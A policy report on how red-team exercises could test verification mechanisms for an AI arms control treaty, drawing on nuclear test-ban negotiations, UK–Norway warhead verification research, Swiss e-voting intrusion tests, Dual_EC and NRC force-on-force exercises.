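The players in an exercise have less information, money and time than a state. A state may know about unpublished flaws in a chip, spend billions of dollars on an attack that a red team could only outline, and begin preparing years before it signs the treaty. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, red-teaming is effective at finding vulnerabilities but sometimes misses them. If a small team fails to defeat a mechanism, that is therefore only weak evidence that a state would fail too.

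A small team's success is all the more convincing because a state would have more resources. If researchers can extract a processor's secret keys with cheap equipment, a state can too. The organisers can also give the team some of a state's advantages, for example by handing over the monitor's design, declaring that the team has bribed a technician, or letting it start with a stolen key.

But the organisers can only give the red team advantages they have thought of. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a system can meet every security goal its designers set and still fail when an attacker "steps outside" their assumptions. Patience is also hard to simulate. A team can assume that a state stockpiled chips for five years, but it can't easily find out how many people would have noticed.

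### Alarms that nobody answers

Most of the exercises described so far end when the verifier detects the violation or fails to. After a detection, governments would still have to agree that the violation happened and respond to it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a US–Chinese agreement much like the imaginary treaty. Daley says the verifier provides "information, not a warning" if it discovers a secret run only after the state has trained and copied the model.

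An alarm does not deter an evader if governments fail to act on it. The three layers in the earlier example had a 0.79 chance of detecting a false declaration, just enough to deter an evader who gains 3 by escaping punishment and loses 1 if punished. If governments act on only 60 per cent of alarms, the chance of punishment falls to 0.47. The average gain from cheating then rises from −0.16 to 1.1, even though the monitoring equipment works as well as before.

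Red teams have good reason to start with detection. No government can respond to a violation it doesn't know about, and engineers can test a sensor without predicting who will be in power in ten years. But designers can build some of the response into the mechanism. Daley suggests that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access. A red team could then attack those provisions by looking for violations just below the level of a serious breach, or for ways to prolong an argument about the evidence until the training run ends.

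### Results go out of date

Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that once took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A red team's finding that nobody could secretly exceed 10²⁴ FLOP might still be correct, but it would offer much less protection. Daley adds that some models gain abilities by using more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run.

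AI can also help the evader search for new routes. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, and an environment that had passed its tests was not secure against them. A few people looking for weaknesses for a week may miss ones that thousands of agents would find.

But the verifier can use the same tools. OpenAI reported the flaws that its AI testing found in Lean, and Lean's developers fixed them. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, with each new attack leading to a better claim. On this view, results normally go out of date, and the organisers should repeat the exercise. Daley recommends short cycles of testing and revision because the scientists who designed the monitoring system for nuclear tests worked on it for two decades.

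Repeated tests help only if the parties can change the mechanism quickly. If a treaty takes three years to amend, a yearly exercise may find weaknesses faster than governments can repair them. A later test also cannot recover secrets that have already leaked. A state that hands over power readings today has to consider what better analysis might later reveal about its laboratories. Results that rest on physical limits, such as the maximum speed of a signal, stay valid much longer.

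### Certificates and excuses

Someone who wants a mechanism adopted may treat a passed test as proof of safety. Audits of software that interprets DNA evidence in criminal cases can be misused in a similar way. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) compares these audits with the relevant standard. Every audit complied on a permissive reading of the standard, but the audits fell short of its goals, such as establishing which kinds of DNA sample the software can handle. If an audit doesn't make that clear, a prosecutor could cite it in a case involving a kind of sample it never covered.

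Details that a report omits can also determine a test's result. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audits of AI benchmarks and found five kinds of error that could produce a false conclusion unnoticed. None of their results passed a six-point check for confirmatory evidence. The study covered only two models and five benchmarks, but a red-team exercise involves similar design choices. For example, a detection rate of 90 per cent might mean very little if the evaders had only two days to prepare.

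Opponents of an agreement can misuse a failed test just as easily. Herley shows that demands for security tend only to grow, because a new attack can justify another safeguard but no observation can prove a safeguard unnecessary. A government that dislikes a treaty can therefore ask for one more safeguard after every exercise. Daley expects some of these demands to be "killer amendments" presented as engineering requirements.

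Some critics oppose the whole idea of an AI arms control agreement, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) do in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, so closing one more loophole would probably not change their minds. Red-team results are more likely to matter to people who would accept a treaty if it worked well enough.

The parties can best protect against both kinds of misuse by agreeing on a narrow claim before the test. The claim should name the evader, the budget, the evasion routes and the result that would count as a failure. A claim such as "Five teams with full access to the design failed to disguise a 30-day training run" is hard to present as a guarantee. If one team succeeds, opponents can still use that result against the mechanism, but everyone else can see which part failed.

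### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections of suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and according to Daley, neither came from a technical expert.

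An invented example shows why science couldn't settle the matter. Suppose there are 30 suspicious tremors a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspecting the site of a test always identifies it. Three random inspections would have a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 76 per cent chance. With the earlier gain of 3 and loss of 1, deterrence requires a chance above 75 per cent, so seven inspections are just enough. If the loss is 5, the chance needs to be above only 37.5 per cent, and three inspections are enough. If there is only one secret test, three inspections have a 10 per cent chance of finding it and seven have a 23 per cent chance, so neither three nor seven would be enough with a loss of 1 or 5.

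Better seismology could have replaced some of these invented figures with measurements, but it would not have settled how much a secret test was worth to the other side, how badly exposure would hurt it, or whether a single undetected test was acceptable. Both governments also had to weigh inspections against the opportunities they created for spying.

People argued in a similar way about decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the tremor. The physics was sound, but opponents of a ban could assume that an evader would find the right rock, dig the cavity unnoticed and leave no other evidence, while supporters could emphasise the difficulty of all this and the consequences for a state that was caught. A red team might have narrowed the argument by estimating the cost of the cavity, but governments would still have had to decide how much risk to accept.

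The negotiators never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. The number of inspections was one obstacle, but the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

### Which weaknesses are tolerable?

A government can accept a known weakness if exploiting it would cost an evader more than the evader would gain. For example, Rahman's simulated run of 10²⁶ FLOP across thousands of small sites would cost billions of dollars and produce a poor model for the money. Few evaders would want that, even if nobody was looking for them. A company would probably find the price absurd, but a state that expected a decisive military advantage might pay it.

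A weakness is also tolerable if the verifier will usually detect its use before it matters. The run with two small sites is cheap, but it takes about 19 months. If the evader has a 10 per cent chance of exposure each month, the verifier has an 86 per cent chance of discovering the run before it ends, which is enough to deter an evader who stands to gain 3 or lose 1. If governments need eight months to respond, only exposure in the first 11 months is early enough. The chance of that is 69 per cent, which is too low to deter the same evader, so the weakness is no longer tolerable. Governments could fix this by responding faster, without changing the definition of a cluster.

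Both tests should account for how often the evader can use the weakness. An evader that hides training in a disused mine has to find and equip another mine to do it again, but one that steals a signing key can send false readings every day until someone notices. The effort and money needed to steal the key may look large compared with the gain from one false reading but trivial compared with the gain from a year of them.

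## Does letting opponents attack a design early build trust?

A government may reject a sound verification scheme because it suspects that a rival designed it to steal secrets or to be easy to cheat. Letting the government's own engineers attack the design before anyone signs can ease that suspicion. Experience with nuclear tests, warheads and online voting suggests that joint testing can persuade people that a method works, but the evidence that it makes them trust each other is much weaker.

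### Trust and confidence

Trust in another party is different from confidence in the means of checking on it. Norway and the United Kingdom draw this distinction in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), which describes their joint research on verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. They point out that a state may trust a neighbour yet have little ability to notice a broken promise, or distrust a rival yet be almost certain of catching it cheating. Researchers at King's College London who worked with the two governments defined confidence as a judgement based on evidence, and trust as a positive expectation about the other party's motives. Norway and the United Kingdom think that verifying warhead dismantlement requires high confidence, however much the parties trust each other.

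People can also cooperate without much trust if they can check on each other. Schweitzer and Ho (2005), in *Trust but Verify*, put 210 people into anonymous pairs for 15 rounds of a game in which one player hands over money and hopes the other will return some. More frequent monitoring made players act more as if they trusted each other, but they also responded to it strategically. Rival governments are likely to respond strategically too, so their cooperation under a treaty would not show that they had come to trust each other.

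The argument for inviting an opponent to attack a design is that doing so should make the opponent more willing to rely on the final version, provided it finds no traps and approves the repairs. By trying to break the design, the opponent learns how it fails and can look for traps, such as a hidden channel that sends secrets to the other side. The opponent also has a say in the repairs, so the final version is partly its own work.

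Learning how a design fails doesn't always raise confidence. A team that expected a design to catch 90 per cent of violations and finds that it catches 60 per cent should become less confident. Each side would also be both an inspector and a potential evader, so a weakness that worries it as an inspector may tempt it as an evader.

As with any failed attack, finding no trap is reassuring only if the engineers could have found one. If an intelligence service built the trap, they might find it only 10 per cent of the time. A government that put the chance of a trap at 20 per cent before the search should still put it at 18 per cent after the engineers find nothing.

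Giving opponents a say in the repairs may persuade them more than only letting them attack the design, because a government that has approved a design will find it harder to dismiss it later as a foreign imposition. But an opponent with a say can also block repairs it doesn't want. And the engineers who become convinced don't decide whether to sign, so they have to convince ministers and generals who were not there.

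Despite these problems, rivals probably can't leave all the testing to neutral experts. According to Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of bilateral verification mechanisms (58 of 61), compared with 53 per cent of those in multilateral agreements. In a treaty between two rivals, the inspectors who have to rely on the design will therefore probably come from the opposing side.

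### Two explosions and a warship

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. More than a decade later they still had not ratified it, and they disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, which calculates the size from how quickly the shock wave crushes a buried cable, while the Soviets preferred seismic readings.

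At a summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to test the methods together, according to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988). In this Joint Verification Experiment, they set off one nuclear explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and another near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. Both teams brought their own equipment to both explosions and compared the results, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The Los Angeles Times (1987) had reported a different plan, in which each side would demonstrate its preferred method at the other's test site. The treaty came into force in 1990.

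The experiment gave each side a good reason to believe the measurements, since neither had to rely on the other's instruments. But nobody tried to cheat, so it was a joint calibration rather than a red-team exercise. It could show how accurately the methods measured an explosion when the host cooperated, but not what would happen if the host used a cavity to weaken the tremor.

The political thaw clearly came first. At the same summit, the two leaders signed a treaty to abolish a class of missiles, and according to the White House statement, the experiment was meant to help them reach an agreement they already wanted. But the thaw had not settled the argument about measurement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the work at the two sites with making ratification possible. This is plausible, although two governments on such good terms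 might have found another solution.

There is also some evidence that the experiments built personal trust. In *The Joint Verification Experiments as a Global Non-Proliferation Exercise*, Shaner says they built "trust and technical respect" between the two countries' weapons scientists. Shaner worked at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, and was speaking at a tenth-anniversary conference, so he had reason to remember the experiments fondly. In the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), an American who took part in the negotiations describes them as very intense because of political concerns, technical difficulties and cultural differences. Both accounts could be true, since people often come to respect each other through difficult work.

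A second experiment had less political support. The Soviet Union wanted to limit ship-launched nuclear cruise missiles, but the US Navy didn't want inspectors on its ships. On 5 July 1989 the Soviet government let physicists recruited by an American campaign group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, hold a radiation detector against a missile launcher on the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. Neither superpower had ever knowingly let outsiders bring such a sensitive instrument so close to one of its warheads.

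The detector took readings for 20 minutes, about 70 cm from the centre of the warhead. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that it found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and would probably have identified them from 4 metres away. The readings did not reveal the warhead's design in detail. The Soviets also tested their own equipment, including a neutron detector carried by a helicopter. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) reports that the helicopter's detector also detected the warhead.

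These results resolved the worry that a radiation measurement would give away a warhead's design, but not the Navy's other objection, that a state could shield its warheads, store them below deck or keep them on shore. The warhead on the *Slava* was easy to detect because its launcher was unshielded and above deck, whereas a red team would have hidden it.

The two superpowers later agreed to declare how many of these missiles they planned to have, but the START treaty did not limit them. The experiment therefore failed to persuade the American government, which had not taken part. That absence may have been one reason, but the Navy also had strong reasons to oppose inspections whatever the physicists found. A successful test can remove a technical objection without changing opponents' other reasons to object.

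### Allies with unequal access

Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any. When the two countries began their joint research in 2007, the Norwegians therefore had to judge whether a warhead was genuine without learning how one worked. The researchers invented a nuclear power called Torland and a non-nuclear state called Luvania. As Reistad describes in *Disarmament Verification* (2016), Norway played Torland in 2008 and 2009, so Britain had to inspect under Norway's restrictions.

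In December 2010 the two countries switched roles, and Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts were told to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. They gave the inspectors no building plans and would not discuss how they made the weapon containers. The inspectors could not tell whether someone might remove material unnoticed, whether their seals would work, or whether the hosts could fake a radiation reading. They left without a complete picture of the building or a suitable plan for inspecting it.

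Yet the visit made the Norwegians trust their hosts more. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), an account of British verification research, reports that Norwegian participants considered the exercise a turning point because it convinced them that the British concerns about security were genuine. The exercise had given them little evidence about the site, so an improvement in trust is a poor sign that a verification method works.

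The two countries also jointly designed an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and displays only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail. Theirs checked whether the proportion of plutonium-239 in a plutonium sample was above a set threshold. The researchers tested it on plutonium in Scotland in 2012 and later improved its accuracy. They also wrote two versions of its software, one in an ordinary programming language and one in a language closer to machine code, to see which was easier to check for tampering.

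The researchers put the complete design documents online in 2016, and outsiders have since analysed the device. This process is close to what supporters of early testing want, since both sides chose the parts and wrote the specification. But after nine years the device was still a research tool. Norway and the United Kingdom explain that it is complicated and slow to check such equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then protect it from tampering. Even a party that helped design a device still has to check that the unit it is given matches the design.

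The two countries are NATO allies with no hostility to overcome, so their success is weak evidence of what rivals could do. Plant also thinks British domestic politics explain part of the government's enthusiasm. In March 2007 the government was asking Parliament to keep the country's nuclear weapons, and more than a quarter of its own party's MPs voted against the plan. Research on disarmament gave it something to offer those MPs. A government may therefore invite others to test a design partly for show, and the invitation doesn't prove that it intends to adopt the result.

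Even very close allies can lose confidence quickly. In 2011 Britain and the United States rehearsed dismantling a mock weapon that contained real nuclear material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* concludes that the exercise showed how easily confidence in the process could be disrupted.

### Students as inspectors

After the 2010 visit, the researchers wanted to know how inspectors form their judgements, so from 2013 they worked with King's College London on a series of role-plays at a nuclear research site in Norway. They had run six by April 2015 and eight by late 2016. Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016) say in *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* that the participants came from Britain, the United States, Russia, Germany, South Africa and Egypt. They were students, and most had presumably never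 inspected anything.

*Seminar on disarmament in Oslo* (Sahling, 2014) describes a 2014 exercise for students. In the scenario, an emergency had switched off the cameras in a store of nuclear weapon components. The students had to establish that nothing illegal had happened while the cameras were off and that every component was in its place. They also had to negotiate with the site's operators, played by British and Norwegian experts. The students attended lectures and a briefing so that everyone knew the rules.

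The researchers controlled the technical information the students received and the human factors that might affect trust, and studied how these influenced the students' conclusions. They collected data through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and comments made during the exercise. The findings are qualitative, so they can show what influenced the inspectors but not how often a friendly host would change a verdict.

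King's College London's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security*, a summary for a British assessment of university research, reports that the relationship between inspectors and hosts affected the results of technical assessments, and warns that this relationship could be "managed or manipulated". Norway and the United Kingdom similarly warn that inspectors who become familiar with their hosts may mistake trust in the people for confidence in the process.

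An evader could use a year of friendly joint work to make the future inspectors less suspicious, which is a serious problem for the idea that early testing should build trust. In the UK–Norway exercises, helpful hosts raised inspectors' confidence, although in the British chemical-weapons trials a host could also seem too helpful. As precautions, the inspecting side could send different people on the real inspections, or decide before each inspection which measurements count as a violation, so that the inspectors' opinion of the hosts has less effect.

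The student exercises may still be better evidence about inexperienced inspectors than about professionals. The students' countries also stood to lose nothing if the students judged wrongly. A better test would vary the hosts' friendliness and honesty separately, so that some friendly hosts were cheating and some rude ones were innocent. The researchers could then see whether friendliness made the inspectors worse at telling cheating hosts from innocent ones.

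### Hacking the ballot box

Switzerland has invited strangers to attack an online voting system, which must satisfy people who may distrust the government or have just lost a vote. Between 2004 and early 2019, 15 cantons allowed some online voting, in more than 300 trials, according to SCRT's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (2023). Swiss Post then prepared a new system meant to reveal any error or manipulation. By law, the system had to be certified and its source code published before its first use. The federal government and the cantons also required a public attack, which ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*.

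The researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague were examining the code before the official test began. They found three critical flaws, some of which could have let somebody change votes without detection, according to PortSwigger's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) reports that nobody managed to hack the electronic ballot box during the test. If the organisers had kept the code secret and counted only successful break-ins, the system would have passed.

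Swiss Post had known about one of the flaws since 2017. It said in a statement on its website, reported in Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting*, that its technology partner, Scytl, had not fully corrected the error. Finding the flaw early made little difference because nobody had made sure the repair was complete.

Swiss Post withdrew online voting from the votes of 19 May 2019 and promised another independent review of the code. According to Swissinfo, the Federal Chancellery had no sign that anyone had used the flaws to change earlier votes, but it decided to review how it licensed and certified such systems. The attack had damaged confidence in the officials' checks as well as in the software. This was reasonable, because certification should have caught at least some of the flaws.

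Swiss Post kept inviting attacks on the revised system. According to Democracy Technologies' *Hackers test Swiss Post voting system* (2022), about 3,400 hackers made more than 60,000 attacks that summer, with rewards of up to €30,000. Three cantons resumed online voting in June 2023. A test in 2024 confirmed one minor flaw. Swissinfo's *Hackers find only minor issues with Swiss Post’s e-voting system* says 7,000 hackers took part, but that figure comes from a count of 6,923 internet addresses, and one person can use several. In 2025, hackers sent in 26 reports, none about the source code or the cryptography, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test*.

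The cantons' return to online voting suggests that officials had become more confident, but they also wanted to offer a convenient service, especially to citizens abroad. In a December 2021 Deloitte survey cited by Democracy Technologies, 84 per cent of the Swiss public thought it important to be able to vote online. The survey measured demand rather than trust, since someone can want online voting and still doubt that the present system is safe. To measure a test's effect on trust, a pollster would have to ask about confidence before and after it, preferably with a comparison group that had not heard the results.

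### Planted and withheld weaknesses

Opponents may also attend a joint test for their own purposes. Suspicion that they are doing so can cause great damage, as the history of encryption standards shows. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved Dual_EC, a random-number generator that the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped write. Encryption uses random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers may be able to read the messages.

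In 2007, about a year after NIST published the random number generator Dual_EC as a standard, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that made its output predictable. Nobody could tell from the constants whether such a number existed. NIST kept the standard despite this warning until 2013, when leaked NSA documents made the suspicion much stronger and NIST advised people to stop using it.

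This episode hurt the NSA's later proposals. In 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices, and American delegates later asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. Independent cryptographers attacked the ciphers for years and published no practical way to break the full versions. But delegates from several countries, including American allies, feared that the NSA knew of a weakness it had not disclosed. In 2018 ISO rejected the ciphers for its standard on lightweight encryption.

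Years of failed attacks had not built enough trust, because the delegates thought the designers knew more than the attackers. An AI treaty could easily face the same problem if one side's intelligence service helps design the monitoring equipment. Designers can reduce suspicion by leaving themselves few free choices and explaining each one. For example, if a device needs a random number, both sides can contribute to it, as in Cankaya and colleagues' design for recording data-centre traffic.

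A rival can also find a weakness and keep quiet about it. Suppose a design has one serious weakness, and each side's team independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding it. If both teams report what they find, the designers hear about the weakness 84 per cent of the time. If the rival's team hides what it finds, the designers hear about it only 60 per cent of the time, and 24 per cent of the time only the rival knows.

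But excluding the rival doesn't remove this danger. If both sides must approve the design, the rival will study it anyway and has no duty to report what it finds. Inviting the rival increases the danger only if it gives the rival access it would not otherwise have. The organisers could plant a few weaknesses and see whether the rival reports them, though a careful rival would report the easy ones and keep the most useful ones secret. The verifier's own team should therefore search as thoroughly as it would without the rival.

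### What a test gives away

A treaty needs enough transparency for each side to see that the other is complying, but that transparency can also reveal weaknesses a rival could exploit in a war. According to Daley in War on the Rocks, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. They think the problem is worst when a state can't check compliance from a distance and inspectors have to enter places where forbidden and permitted work happen side by side.

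The 1967 American field test of weapon inspections illustrates the trade-off. Inspectors who could take photographs and identify radioactive materials caught 53 per cent of the fake weapons, and experts scored the secrets these inspectors saw at 27. With X-rays, inspectors caught 62 per cent, but the score rose to 97. Suppose an evader gains 3 by cheating undetected and loses 3 if caught. Inspectors must then catch more than half of the fakes to deter cheating, and the access that included photographs is just enough. But if the host will not reveal secrets scoring more than 20, no level of access in the test satisfies both sides.

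Punishment can partly replace disclosure here. If an evader's loss when caught falls from 3 to 2, inspectors must catch more than 60 per cent of evasions, which only X-rays can do. Governments that can't agree on strong penalties may therefore need to accept more intrusive inspections, which some will refuse.

How easily the forbidden thing can be distinguished from legitimate ones also matters. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold commercial secrets. Data centres fall somewhere in between, since they are large industrial buildings but the same chips may serve ordinary customers, a company's research and a military programme. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might also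 learn how quickly the state can assemble computing power and where its shortages are.

Daley proposes that AI monitoring systems should be filterable, meaning that the data showing compliance is separate from everything else and the inspected party can check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. An information barrier does the first part for plutonium by showing the inspector only the final answer. But even simple answers can reveal something if the inspector receives enough of them. For example, a long series of declarations from a data centre might show how often a laboratory starts a new experiment. Daley admits that nobody knows whether filtering would work against a state.

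Better analysis makes the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets harder to avoid, because a program that detects a secret training run may also extract more secrets from the records of a legitimate one. The inspected state would then want to release less data, which would make cheating harder to detect, so inspectors might ask for more data.

A joint test also discloses information, and does so before any treaty exists. If the negotiations fail, each side keeps what it has learned about the other's equipment, staff and methods. The teams may also learn how the other side thinks about cheating. Dummy materials and invented countries like Torland help limit what is disclosed, and an AI test could use published models and rented chips so that the inspectors see nothing of value. These substitutes make the test less realistic, because people behave differently when they have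 no real secrets to protect.

Confidence in a design also can't give a country a reason to restrain itself. Daley points out that a country might believe a lead in AI would give it a lasting and decisive advantage. That country would gain little from monitoring that warned its rivals, even if the equipment worked perfectly. Its engineers might agree after a joint test that the design was sound, and its government could still refuse to sign.

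### Chips that neither side trusts

China and the United States already distrust each other over AI chips. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued that adding such controls would give hackers a dangerous weakness to exploit.

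A denial from the manufacturer can't settle this, because the buyer can't easily check it. A modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors, too many for a buyer to examine. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. China also had a commercial reason to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, so the accusation may have reflected more than security concerns.

The dispute is still a warning for designers of verification systems. A feature that lets an American official confirm a chip's location looks to a Chinese official like a tracking device. The Chip Security Act would require such checks without giving China any say in how they work. If a treaty relied on the same features, one side would begin by suspecting a trap. A search that found no trap might change few minds, as happened with Simon and Speck.

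Openly auditable monitoring hardware would give both sides more to examine. Its design would be published, it would be made from simple parts, and each side could take some of the finished devices apart. The UK–Norway information barrier is a partial example, because it used standard commercial components and its designers published their work. Baker and colleagues also advise keeping monitoring devices simple.

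Published drawings don't show that a factory followed them, so the parties would also have to examine the devices themselves. Checking a random fifth of the devices would probably expose an alteration made to many of them but would usually miss one made to a single device, as with the zones in the British practice inspections. The engineers might also fail to recognise a small change inside a commercial component. Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on shared chips because of that risk.

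Rivals have at least discussed verification tools before. Plant reports that British experts held a technical exchange on nuclear verification at China's nuclear weapons laboratory in Mianyang in about 2014. Almost nothing else about it is public, and he assumes there were no further meetings. The exchange suggests that such contact is possible between governments that are not close allies, but it doesn't show that the contact changed anyone's mind.

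An American–Chinese test of AI monitoring could follow the format of the 1988 explosions. Each side would bring its own power probe to a data centre in the other's country and measure the same published model as it trained and answered questions. Once the teams agreed on these readings, each could try to disguise training from the other, which the scientists in 1988 never did with their explosions. Before and after the test, the organisers could ask both teams how often they expected to catch a violation and, separately, whether they thought the other government would keep its word. If only the first answer improved, the test would have raised confidence in the monitoring but not trust in the other government.

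## Who should run the tests, and what should be published?

A rival's engineers have good reason to look for flaws in a verification scheme but less reason to report them. The other possible testers also have drawbacks: the scheme's designers, an outside team hired by a government, the companies or states that must obey the rule, and members of the public, whom the organisers could reward for each flaw they find.

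### Four kinds of tester

Designers know the mechanism best and can start repairing a flaw as soon as they find it. A colleague of the treaty drafters at MIRI reported the distributed-training problem described earlier, so in-house testing can work. But designers tend to repeat their own assumptions when they attack their own mechanism, and they have a reputation to protect.

A hired team can bring skills the designers lack, such as taking chips apart or forging records. But if the designers choose and pay the team, it may go easy on them to win the next contract. A regulator could instead pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and plant a few known weaknesses to check that the team searches properly.

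Regulated parties know things outsiders don't, such as which records their staff fill in from memory. But they have to pay for any new safeguards the tests lead to, and they may keep the results to themselves. For example, DNA suppliers screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences, but *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) identifies few suppliers that attack their own screening. The scale and results of those tests are unknown.

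Members of the public owe the designers nothing, and some will try ideas that professionals would dismiss. However, they can attack only what the organisers publish or lend them, and a search that costs c and has a chance p of finding a flaw makes financial sense only if the reward is more than c/p. An engineer with a one-in-ten chance of success after three months' work costing €50,000 would need a reward of more than €500,000. Swiss Post's top reward for attacking its voting system was €30,000, which at the same odds justifies only €3,000 of work. Rewards of that size can cover searches of published code but not a laboratory attack on a chip.

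| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Low | Know the design, may not be good attackers | Full | Want the design to work, dislike embarrassment |
| Hired team | Depends on who pays | High, if the buyer can judge it | Whatever the contract allows | Wants to be hired again |
| Regulated parties | Low | Know daily operations | Full at their own sites | Strong to find flaws, weak to report them |
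| Public | High | Varies enormously | Published material | Depends on the reward |

Organisers can combine these groups. For example, regulated companies could explain how their records go wrong, and a team paid by the regulator could use those explanations to plan its attacks.

### Guards and attackers from one company

When an industry chooses its own mock attackers, they may be weaker than a real enemy, as sometimes happened at American nuclear power plants. Since 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run exercises in which a mock attack force tries to damage equipment that protects the nuclear fuel, while the plant's guards try to stop it. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), the attackers in the 1990s were guards from the same plant, guards from other plants, or police officers. In trial exercises after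 September 2001, NRC staff found that these teams did not always attack as well as a credible enemy would.

The NRC's staff considered forming a government team but could not have hired the 40 people it needed by the October 2004 deadline. In December 2003 the commissioners instead asked the industry to train a national pool of attackers. Industry representatives had wanted to leave the teams as they were because they worried that a permanent team would become more skilled than the attackers plants were legally required to resist. The concern was reasonable, but the NRC could address it by limiting the attackers' numbers and weapons rather than by keeping them inexperienced.

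In June 2004 the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gave the contract to supply the mock attackers to Wackenhut, which already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The watchdog group POGO called this "a blatant conflict of interest". Public Citizen, a campaign group, pointed out that the attackers could easily hold back against Wackenhut's guards to protect the company's other contracts. A manager at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also wondered whether the attackers might be more aggressive at plants guarded by competitors.

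The NRC asked the industry to deal with the problem. In September 2004 the industry promised that the attackers' manager would report to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its guard business, that the attack team would include guards from other companies, and that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked. The NRC told POGO that separating the attack team from the guard business would make the attackers independent.

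The NRC Office of the Inspector General considered these steps reasonable but concluded that they could not guarantee separation. The NRC could not enforce the promises because they were voluntary. The institute could check two of them against staff lists, but had to rely on the chief executive's word about whom the manager really answered to. In March 2006 that manager moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut. Someone on loan to the institute from a plant operator may also have told the operator when one of its plants would be tested.

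The NRC kept control of the exercises. It chose the targets, approved the attackers' plans, sent contractors to follow the attackers and decided the result. Its inspectors knew how long guards should take to move between posts, so they could spot a guard who reacted suspiciously fast. The Inspector General's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign of cheating. The NRC said active-duty special forces also evaluated the attackers. One commissioner thought the earlier system, in which plants supplied their own attackers, had deserved more suspicion.

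There was no proof that this conflict of interest led to a rigged test, but mild favouritism would have been hard to detect. If attackers had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at competitors' sites but only a 10 per cent chance at Wackenhut's, one result from each of the country's 64 sites, split about evenly between the two groups, would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Even then, Wackenhut could reply that its guards were better.

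In June 2003 the Department of Energy offered to supply the attackers instead, but NRC staff left the offer out of the written options they gave the commissioners. The department would probably have used a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no nuclear power plants, which would have reduced the conflict of interest without removing it. A later edition of the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes separation between attackers and guards as an NRC requirement. An AI regulator would do better to write that requirement into the rule before anyone awards a contract.

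### Testing while the design can still change

The NRC introduced its new exercises gradually. It began with tabletop drills at seven plants, then ran pilot exercises at 14, which showed that the attackers lacked skill. After another round under a new definition of the threat, it began testing every plant at least once every three years. Designers of an AI mechanism could follow a similar sequence.

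| When to test | What to attack | What designers can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before negotiators fix the text | Definitions, thresholds, exemptions, inspection rights | Almost everything |
| Before anyone orders hardware | Prototype sensors, seals and chips | The device and the rules for using it |
| Before entry into force | A whole site with real staff and records | Procedures, training and perhaps the starting date |
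| Regularly afterwards | The working mechanism | Software and procedures, but the text only by amendment |

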